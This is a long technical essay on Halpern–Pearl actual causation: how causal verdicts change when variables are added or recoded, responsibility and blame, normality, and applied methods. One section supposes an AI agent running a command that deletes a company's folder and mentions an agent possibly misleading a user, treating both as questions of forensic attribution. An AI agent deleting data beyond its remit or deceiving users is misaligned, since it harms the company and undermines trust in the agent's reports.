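Someone looking for causal facts that do not depend on a model might hope that verdicts eventually stop changing as models become more detailed. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that if a verdict stays the same from some point on as one adds variables, that is a strong reason to accept it.

Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that the verdict may never settle as variables are added, even if every addition is conservative, meaning that it preserves all relations between the old variables. The proof uses the 2005 definition and starts with two unconnected events, A = 1 and B = 1. Add a variable X, which is actually 1, and let B be 0 if A and X are both 0. When X is set to 0, B depends on A, so A = 1 is a cause of B = 1. Next add Y, which copies X, and let B also be 0 if A = 1 while X and Y differ.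 A = 1 is then no longer a cause, because the sufficiency condition must hold even when one of X and Y returns to its actual value and the other stays at 0, which makes B = 0. Adding further pairs of variables makes the verdict alternate forever.

The modified definition does not allow this. Its witnesses freeze variables only at their actual values, and a conservative addition preserves both those values and the result of every intervention on the old variables. So a witness in the smaller model is still a witness in the larger one. It follows that:

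*Under the modified definition, conservative additions can turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause, but never back.*

The verdict on a conjunction can change at most twice. The conjunction may gain a witness and become a cause, and later one of its parts may gain a witness, so that the conjunction is no longer minimal and stops being a cause. Adding SH and BH to the bottle model caused the second change for the conjunction of the two throws.

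The verdict must therefore settle eventually, but nobody can be sure that it already has, because adding a variable can still change it. If an event A = 1 makes no difference to a later outcome, a modeler can add a variable X that is 1 exactly when A is 0, and let the outcome fail if A and X are both 0. The relations among the original variables stay the same, but A = 1 now counts as a cause, because the outcome fails if A is set to 0 while X is held at its actual value of 0. The railway switch example with its track variables has this structure. Whether a real system contains such an X is an empirical question.

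Halpern is not alarmed by the instability, because he thinks verdicts should change as we discover more. A child may first think that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle and later learn that the rock has to hit it. He also proves that non-causes stay non-causes if we treat it as abnormal for a new variable to violate its equation and accept only witnesses at least as normal as what actually happened. He calls this a strong assumption, and it would be too strong for the modified definition, where Suzy's witness holds BH at 0 even though Billy throws and nothing blocks his rock. That violates the equation for BH, so Suzy's throw would no longer be a cause.

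*Actual causality in fault trees* contains a practical example of a verdict that changes. In Utrecht, members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when fish are waiting at a lock. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails (EF), or if both the public (PF) and the operator (OF) fail to raise the alert:

LF = EF ∨ (PF ∧ OF)

One day the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is at work. Under the original 2001 definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock's failure, because one may suppose that the electricity had worked and the operator had not been at work. Adding a variable for "the alert fails", AF = PF ∧ OF, does not change how the lock behaves, but the public's failure is no longer a cause, since the alert did not actually fail. Halpern and Hitchcock had conjectured that new variables matter only if they change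 the pattern of paths in the graph. AF is a counterexample under the 2001 definition, because it adds no new path from a cause to the outcome and only joins two existing ones, but it is not a counterexample under the 2005 definition they were using.

Under the modified definition, verdicts on the basic failures in a fault tree depend only on which of them happened and which combinations make the system fail. Intermediate variables make no difference because these trees use only "and" and "or". Undoing failures therefore can't cause new ones, so freezing another variable at its actual value can only keep a failure in place. In the bottle story, the equation for BH needs "not", which is why freezing a variable helps establish a cause there.

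This stability does not extend to recoding, because the theorem takes the basic events as given. Both models of the hospital's lights were a single "or" gate, but they gave different verdicts on supply A.

### Why adding differs from recoding

When adding a variable to a model changes the verdict, there is a case for trusting the larger model, because it contains everything in the smaller one. This reason doesn't apply to recoding, which replaces one description of the same states with another, because neither description contains the other.

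The bottle story can illustrate both. The starting model has four variables, ST, BT, SH and BS, and the equations SH = ST and BS = SH ∨ BT. Adding BH gives the original five-variable model, and adding P gives the recoded one. Both additions are conservative, so the two larger models give the same results for every intervention on the four variables they share. But Suzy's throw, ST, is a cause of the shattering in only one of them. Adding the missing variable to either model would break the rule against logically related variables, so a larger standard model cannot settle the question.

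*Equivalent Causal Models* calls models equivalent if they agree on all essential causal information about their common variables, and leaves models connected by a translation of values for later work. The aim is to reach conclusions that hold whatever variables one discovers or leaves out. Some differences, such as the number of steps or paths between two variables, don't count as essential. For example, a model with E = 2C should be equivalent to one in which A and B each copy C and E = A + B.

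The models with BH and P agree about every intervention on their common variables. If that were enough to make them equivalent, the HP definitions would be wrong to give them different verdicts. A defender of the definitions would answer that the fifth variable, BH or P, matters because it determines what one can hold fixed. Stopping Billy's rock is a simple intervention on BH in one model, but it makes P a copy of SH in the other. This answer is reasonable if stopping one rock is more basic than holding P fixed, but the equations alone do not show that it is.

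### Which actions count as interventions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* shows that experiments can't settle which variables are right until one has decided which real actions count as which interventions.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia says he must have intervened on A too. He tries other things until A stays the same, and she declares her model confirmed. If B caused A instead, she could have followed the same procedure and reached the same conclusion.

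Sofia counts an action as the intended intervention only if it has the predicted effect. Under this circular interpretation, every model that fits the passive observations also passes every experiment. The paper then lists four conditions that a better interpretation might be expected to meet:

- An action that has exactly the effect of some intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
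- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions one is considering.
- An action that creates dependencies the graph doesn't allow does not count as an intervention.

Each condition seems harmless alone, but together they lead back to the circular interpretation for every action that changes the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. Its effect fits the graph by the fourth condition, so some intervention b reproduces that effect, if necessary by changing every variable's mechanism at once. The third condition lets us add b to the list without affecting d. The action then also counts as b by the first condition, and b and d must have the same predicted effect by the second, so the effect predicted for d must be correct.

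One therefore has to give up a condition, and one option is to accept only hard interventions. The paper tests this on a stylised model of cholesterol and heart disease in which each unit of LDL raises the average disease score by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Someone who has recorded only total cholesterol would predict from the observed correlation that an extra unit raises the score by 0.5. An action that adds a unit of LDL raises it by 2, so their model fails. Under the circular interpretation, one could say that the action had also interfered with heart disease directly.

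Another option is to explain each action by a change to a single variable where possible, so that a model fails if an action really changes several. This can be too strict, because few models pass if the list of possible actions is long. A third is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. For example, people in a smoking study should not also take up exercise, since that is not the simplest way to start smoking. But this requires a measure of simplicity. Suppose someone can go to any of three places on the left, two of which give a reward, and a model predicts a reward two times out of three for going left. The model is correct if the simplest action is to pick a place at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest place and that place gives no reward.

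In the bottle example, a choice of basic actions can single out SH and BH, which the rules for variables could not do. Suppose the basic actions are to hold a net in front of Suzy's rock or in front of Billy's, and we require each to be a hard intervention on one variable. SH and BH meet this requirement. SH and P fail because a net in front of Billy's rock makes P equal to SH, whereas a hard intervention would cut P off from SH. BH and P fail because a net in front of Suzy's rock changes how both respond to her throw. If we allowed soft interventions, SH and P would pass, which matches the earlier finding that soft interventions leave a variable mixed with its causes.

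The nets give us a reason to prefer SH and BH only because we took those variables as basic. If we had a machine that held P fixed by letting exactly one rock through, SH and P might look more natural. So the privileged coordinates, if there are any, depend on what people or agents can do to the system and on a prior agreement about how to describe those actions. Relabelling the variables doesn't change which actions are available, so the choice of variables is less arbitrary than the relativist claims, although nature doesn't fix it either.

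*What is causal about causal models and representations?* concludes that there is no unique causal representation. It calls a representation causal if some model of it correctly predicts the effects of actions under a stated interpretation. A representation that maps everything to 0 can meet this definition, so we also need to require that the representation be useful. If each possible action changes the mechanism of only one latent variable, then reordering the variables or recoding each one separately keeps the representation causal under the single-variable interpretation. Representations that can't be reached by these changes may also be causal.

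Identifying the variables does not guarantee validity, because identifiability theorems make assumptions about the actions behind the training data, and later actions may be different. A representation learned from single-variable changes can fail when an action changes two variables at once. In a related example the paper gives from language model research, developers might try to make a model more honest through human feedback or through training on written principles, and there is no established convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention on "honesty".

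## Attributing an outcome to an AI agent's action

Suppose an AI agent runs a command on a company's servers, and the next morning a folder is missing. The company wants to know whether the command caused the loss. The log records the command and anyone can see that the folder is gone, so the action and the outcome are both anchored, meaning that people can identify them without a learned representation. The events in between are harder to describe, and the company may have only a model of them whose variables a machine-learning system extracted from monitoring data.

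If the action and the outcome can be identified without the learned representation, ambiguity in the learned variables affects only the states between them, and many verdicts don't depend on how one describes those states. A log can show that an agent ran a delete command, but it may not show that the agent misled a user. If investigators need a learned representation to decide whether it did, the results below don't apply.

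### But-for verdicts with unknown states in between

Let A be the action, with actual value a, let Y be the outcome, with actual value y, and let Z be the latent states between them. The but-for test looks for an alternative action a′ such that

(M, u) ⊨ [A ← a′] Y ≠ y

This formula doesn't mention Z. Take a second model M̂ that replaces Z with Ẑ = T(Z), where T is any invertible transformation, and let û be its context for the same case. If both models predict the same outcome for every action in the actual case, the formula is true in both or false in both. So:

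*If the action and the outcome are anchored, and two models agree on what each action would have led to in the actual case, they agree on whether the action was a but-for cause.*

T can be a rotation, a warped grid or a mixture of unrelated variables. Since every but-for cause is an HP cause, a positive verdict also holds under all three HP definitions.

The models must agree about each action. Replacing supply B with D = A xor B in the hospital model made supply A a but-for cause of the lights being on, but only because the new model wrongly predicted that the lights would go out without A. Switching off A would have revealed the mistake.

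The two lamp models showed that ordinary experiments can't fully confirm the condition. But exogenous isomorphism, which matches the models' noise terms, guarantees it.

Researchers can rerun part of what a software agent did. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats an agent's run as a causal model, resamples one logged step from the same policy and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. The shift is evidence about the step's effect, but it does not by itself establish a Halpern–Pearl verdict, which compares two outcomes in the same context.

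*Who Broke the System?* (2026) studies failures in groups of language-model agents and looks for the earliest step at which an ideal action would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test with one alternative action. A language model estimates from the log which step meets this condition, but nobody reruns the system with the ideal action in place. The natural objection is the title of another paper, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). If the language model misjudges what the ideal action would have led to, a better description of the states in between won't correct the verdict.

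An agent's action often affects the outcome through the later responses of other agents, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes. The but-for test lets those responses change along with the action. Holding one of those responses fixed is a different test that requires a witness.

### Backups and anchored witnesses

Suppose a clean-up script would have deleted the folder at midnight if the agent hadn't already deleted it. The agent's command is then not a but-for cause, because the folder would have been missing by morning anyway. The case has the same structure as the bottle story, with the agent as Suzy and the script as Billy. To show that the command was a cause, we have to hold fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing.

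If only the learned model represents this fact, mixing can remove the witness. But if the script keeps a log of what it deletes, the fact is anchored too, and the earlier argument extends to it. The formula

(M, u) ⊨ [A ← a′, W ← w] Y ≠ y

mentions only anchored variables if every variable in W is anchored. The action therefore remains a cause under any invertible mixing of the latent states, provided the models agree about the outcome of each combined change to the anchored variables in the actual case.

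*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) gives an example from lending. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, so her gender is not a but-for cause. But Alice never failed a credit check, because the bank never ran one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. The fact held fixed is called the witness. The bank's records would show whether she had failed a check, so the witness doesn't depend on how a learned model describes the rest of the process.

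This is a good reason to log what backup systems do, including when they do nothing.

### A procedure with three answers

Without an anchored witness, one can still reach a verdict in some cases by using the blocks that an identifiability theorem separates. Suppose the theorem determines each block of latent variables up to an inner recoding, and treat every anchored variable other than the action and the outcome as a block of its own. Assume also that the competing models agree about each block as a whole. The following procedure then works for a single action under the modified definition:

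1. Change the action to each alternative and let everything else respond. If the outcome fails to occur for any alternative, the answer is "cause" in every representation.
2. Repeat the test while freezing each possible union of whole blocks at its actual state. If the outcome fails to occur in any of these tests, the answer is again "cause" in every representation.
3. If neither test succeeds, check whether the blocks change when the action changes and nothing is frozen. If every block stays in its actual state for every alternative action, the answer is "not a cause by itself" in every representation.
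4. If some block does change, the answer is "may depend on the representation", and one has to check the admissible recodings.

Step 2 relies on the whole-block witness rule. Step 3 works because freezing a block, or part of one, has no effect if it is already in its actual state, so every possible freeze gives the same result as step 1.

Step 3 can require only that blocks with more than one variable stay in their actual states throughout the tests in steps 1 and 2. A block with a single variable may change, because step 2 already tests the effect of freezing it.

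The table applies the procedure to the bottle story. The throws and the shattering are anchored, and the two hits are latent.

| Action | Blocks for the hits | But-for test | Freezing whole blocks | Hits after the change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | one block for both | shatters | shatters | (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) | may depend |
| Billy's throw | one block for both | shatters | shatters | stays at (1, 0) | not a cause by itself |
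| Suzy's throw | one block for each | shatters | stays whole if we freeze Billy's hit | not needed | cause |

When both hits share a block, the verdict on Suzy's throw varies, because replacing BH with P = SH xor BH makes the throw only part of a cause. The verdict on the agent's command would vary in the same way if a learned model stored the agent's deletion and the script's deletion in one block.

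With SH and P, Billy's throw is still part of a cause under all three definitions, but it is a full cause only under the original and updated definitions.

The number of tests grows quickly. With ten blocks and four alternative actions, there are 4,096, including the but-for tests. Each test requires a model that correctly predicts what happens when the action changes while a block stays fixed. A log of ordinary operation may contain no such cases.

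If a theorem allows any rotation or affine map of the latent variables, all of those variables belong to one block. Step 2 then freezes either all the latent states or none. Freezing them all can reveal a cause only if the action affects the outcome by a route outside the latent states. Most questions about backups will therefore get the answer "may depend".

### Degrees of responsibility

A company may also want to know how responsible an action is for an outcome. Using the original HP definition, Chockler and Halpern measure this in *Responsibility and Blame* by how much else would have had to change for the outcome to depend on the event. Let k be the smallest number of other variables that a witness sets to values they did not actually have. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the event is not a cause.

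Suppose Mr B wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 for the win. If he wins by 6 votes to 5, each of his voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a version of the degree of responsibility for the modified definition. An event's degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest total, over all causes that include the event, of the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables that the witness freezes. If no cause includes the event, its degree is 0. In the 11–0 election, any six votes together are a cause with nothing frozen, so each voter again has degree 1/6.

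A but-for cause has degree 1 in both versions. So if an agent's anchored action was a but-for cause, it has degree 1 in every representation that correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions. Lower degrees are less stable because they depend on counting variables.

To see this, let V₁ to V₁₁ be the votes, with 1 for Mr B and 0 for his opponent. Keep V₁, but replace each other vote with a variable for whether that voter disagrees with voter 1:

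Dᵢ = V₁ xor Vᵢ, for i = 2 to 11.

In the actual vote, all ten differences are 0. If we hold them at 0 and switch V₁, all the other voters switch too, and Mr B loses 0–11. Chockler and Halpern's version of the degree of responsibility doesn't count variables that keep their actual values, so V₁ has a degree of 1 instead of 1/6. V₁ is a cause under the original definition in both representations, so the degree can change even when the verdict does not.

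This happens even if the model correctly predicts that Mr B would win 10–1 if only voter 1 switched. The differences then depend on V₁, but a witness can still hold them at 0. The version for the modified definition counts each frozen variable. Making Mr B lose requires freezing five differences, so V₁ keeps its degree of 1/6. If the context sets the differences directly, no freezing is necessary and V₁ has a degree of 1 in this version too.

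### What each ambiguity does to the degree

Reordering the variables or recoding each one separately leaves both versions of the degree unchanged, because every witness has a counterpart with the same number of frozen variables and the same number of altered variables.

Recoding the variables within a block can change an action's degree of responsibility even if the verdict does not change. Suppose a bottle breaks if a force of more than 5 units hits it, and Billy's rock would have hit it with a force of 10 if Suzy had not thrown. The two components of this force form their own block. If the force lies entirely along the first axis, we can remove Suzy's throw and save the bottle by freezing that component at its actual value of 0. Under the modified definition, we count her throw and the frozen component, so her degree is 1/2. After we rotate the axes by 45°, freezing one component leaves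 a force of about 7, which still breaks the bottle. We have to freeze both, so her degree falls to 1/3, although her throw is still a cause.

Treating the block as one variable gives 1/2 whatever its inner coordinates are, so a stable degree requires an agreement to count whole blocks.

Mixing a variable with its causes can change both the degree and the verdict. The table compares the original bottle model with the one that replaces BH with P.

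| Variables for the hits | Suzy, original definition | Billy, original definition | Suzy, modified definition | Billy, modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SH and BH | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| SH and P | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the modified definition, Suzy's degree of responsibility is the same whether the model uses SH and BH or SH and P, even though her throw is a cause in the first model and only part of a cause in the second. The count is two in both models, consisting of her throw and a frozen variable in the first and both throws in the second.

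Affine maps and other transformations that mix variables can move the degree from one extreme to the other. For example, the second trolley's position had a degree of 0 for the alarm, but a degree of 1 in the model where the context directly set that position and the sum of the two positions.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which values a model allows. In an example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If the first voter can split the votes evenly, the second voter has a degree of 1/2. Without splitting, the single vote could never matter, so the second voter's degree would be 0. A learned representation that recorded only which candidate received most of the first voter's votes would merge an even split with other values or leave it out, which could change the second voter's degree.

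### Blame

To calculate a degree of responsibility, we must know both the model and the context. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks he is equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

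One can also assess blame relative to the beliefs an agent should have had. In another example, a doctor treats a patient with a drug, not knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known about the side effect and checked the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern don't claim to measure moral responsibility, since their definitions leave out intentions and available alternatives.

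Because blame averages over models as well as contexts, it might seem to offer a way around ambiguous representations. Suppose we give the model with SH and BH a probability of q and the model with SH and P a probability of 1 − q. Using the degrees for the original definition, the averages are

- Suzy: q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2
- Billy: (1 − q)/2

But the data fit both models equally well, so they don't determine q. Suzy's average could be anywhere from 1/2 to 1, and Billy's from 0 to 1/2. The marksmen's uncertainty is about a fact, namely who had the bullet, whereas the two bottle models can describe the same events, so there may be no fact about which one is right. Reporting the whole range would be more honest than choosing a value of q.

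### Normality

People's judgments about causes also depend on what they consider normal. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. If the variables are "the assassin does not add poison" and "the bodyguard adds antidote", the victim survives if either is 1. The forest fire has the same equation, because either lightning or a match was enough to start it. Most people would accept the lightning and the match as causes of the fire but would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

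Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality can separate the two cases. If poisoning is abnormal enough, one can reject a witness that requires the assassin to add poison. Their notion of normality covers statistical regularities, moral rules, laws, company policies and the proper functioning of machines. Presumably it covers an AI agent's instructions too.

No identifiability theorem supplies a ranking of what is normal. Two companies could have identical servers and data, but if only one allows its agents to delete old folders, the same delete command would be normal there and abnormal at the other. The ranking has to come from the companies' rules. Those rules should refer to anchored events, such as commands, because the meaning of a rule about a learned coordinate would change with the representation.

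Statistical normality looks easier to learn, but it can also depend on the coordinates. With finitely many states, an invertible recoding preserves each state's probability, and therefore the ranking by probability. For continuous variables, a natural substitute is to rank values by probability density, but recoding even a single variable can change this ranking. Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value is equally normal. Its square, Ẑ = Z², has density 1/(2√ẑ), so small values rank as more normal than large ones. Ranking events such as "the robot stops within 10 metres" avoids this problem, because their probabilities stay the same as long as the threshold is translated into the new coordinates.

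Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, try to build normality into the definition of a cause. When a robot pushes a block across a table in a room full of objects, every object could count as a cause of the block's movement under existing definitions, because someone could have put it in the way. They instead divide the possible states into sets according to which variables the outcome depends on within each set, and choose the division that uses the fewest variables overall. A distant obstacle then doesn't count as a cause, because in states like the actual one, the block's movement doesn't depend on the obstacle's position.

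Their learning method trains one neural network to choose the relevant variables in each state and another to predict the outcome from those variables alone. In a simulated pushing task, its error in identifying causes was 13%, compared with 22% for the best of three other methods. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, it was 3.6%, compared with 10%. The researchers supplied variables such as the action, gripper, block and ball, and the simulator recorded which objects actually interacted.

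Mixing these variables could undo the benefit. In a simple version of the task, a mover at position m advances to m + 1 unless an obstacle is there. Suppose a learned representation keeps the obstacle's position o but replaces m with the sum S = m + o. If nothing is in the way, the mover's next position is S − o + 1. This depends on both S and o, so on a long track even a distant obstacle would count as a cause of that position in almost every state.

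### How other methods choose their variables

Mixing is much less of a threat when a plan or an engineer names the variables. Alechina and colleagues build causal models from team plans, which assign tasks to agents and specify what must be true before each task can start. In one of their plans, one agent must lay cables for traffic signals before another surfaces the road. The resulting equations use only "and" and "or", so one can check for causes in polynomial time. A learned variable such as the xor of two preconditions would break this structure.

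Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, avoid causal graphs because complex systems have too many variables. Treating an Atari game's raw data as variables gives nearly 30,000 at each time step. They instead define the "grit" of an outcome as the lowest probability it can have under any choice of later actions. Roughly, an event is a cause if it raises the expected grit, the increase lasts until the outcome happens, and the event's own variables contribute more to the increase than any opposing variables take away.

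Changing coordinates leaves the total change in grit the same but can change how much each coordinate contributes. If only the state variables are mixed, the contribution of an agent's action stays the same, because changing the action while holding the state fixed means the same thing in all coordinates. The verdict on the action can still change, because the other contributions can. Suppose an action raises grit by 0.3. Grit also depends one for one on the state variable x₁, which stays constant, while x₂, which does not affect grit, rises by 0.5. Nothing opposes the action in these coordinates, so it can be a cause. If we replace x₁ with S = x₁ + x₂, S contributes +0.5 and x₂ contributes −0.5. The opposing contribution is now larger than the action's, so the action is no longer a cause.

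*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the modified HP definition to the inputs of a neural network. It assumes that a causal model with binary variables is already given. Its algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output to rule out whole groups of possible witnesses at once. With a limit of 180 seconds per run, the algorithm found every minimal cause in all test runs on models with up to 28 variables. Checking each possibility separately took too long on models with 22 or more variables.

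Their loan example shows how mixing could affect such a method. A network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more means high risk. The applicant has high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure. High expenses are a but-for cause, since removing them lowers the score to 0.41. Negative cashflow is a cause only if we hold the lack of unsecured exposure fixed. Otherwise, correcting this applicant's cashflow would lead to unsecured exposure, and the applicant would still be high risk.

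If we replace unsecured exposure, X₄, with E = X₂ xor X₄, where X₂ is negative cashflow, the actual value of E is 1. When X₂ changes from 1 to 0, X₄ changes from 0 to 1, so E stays at 1 whether or not we freeze it. The applicant remains high risk, so negative cashflow is only part of a cause, together with E. The verdict on high expenses doesn't change, because it doesn't need a witness.

Strobel and colleagues also tested the effect of ignoring the causal relations between inputs. On synthetic models, doing so found only 33% of the true minimal causes. They then studied a network that selects households in a US food-assistance programme for reviews of benefit errors, using a causal model based on the programme's regulations. Ignoring the relations between inputs raised the median number of reported causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal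 model. Correct variables therefore don't guarantee correct causes if the equations are wrong. The researchers assume that their own equations are right, so these figures can't be used to check them.

In software debugging, the variables can be pieces of source code. Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, change parts of a program and check whether a failing test then passes or fails differently. They rank each part by its approximate degree of responsibility, with penalties for large changes and for changes that break other tests. On 827 bugs from 17 Java projects, the method ranked the faulty code first for 103 bugs, compared with 89 for the best of eight existing methods. It ranked the faulty code in the top ten for 301 bugs, compared with 270.

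The penalties account for much of this improvement. Responsibility alone ranked the faulty code first for only 50 bugs.

Mixing isn't a problem here because each variable corresponds to an identifiable piece of text, but the size of the pieces matters. If a test passes only when two lines both change, each line has a degree of 1/2, while a single variable covering both lines has a degree of 1. Navaratnarajah and colleagues leave the effect of such choices to future work.

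The model also has no variables between the code and the test result. If one fault stops a program before another would have produced the same error, there is no intermediate variable to hold fixed that could distinguish them. Both faults get 1/2, as Suzy and Billy do in the model without the hit variables. The method can distinguish the faults only if the second produces a different error, which it counts as a change in the outcome.

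Urbaniak and colleagues address a different difficulty, the exponential growth in the number of possible witnesses. Their method samples sets of variables to hold fixed and averages the results, using a trained causal model to simulate what would have happened. They prove that, under certain conditions, an event gets a positive score exactly when it is an HP cause. In Alice's case, the method ranks her gender above her credit if it can hold variables fixed, and below it if it can't. Because the method averages only over sets of variables within one representation, mixing can still change the score. They acknowledge that a more flexible neural network doesn't solve this kind of problem, since many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well.
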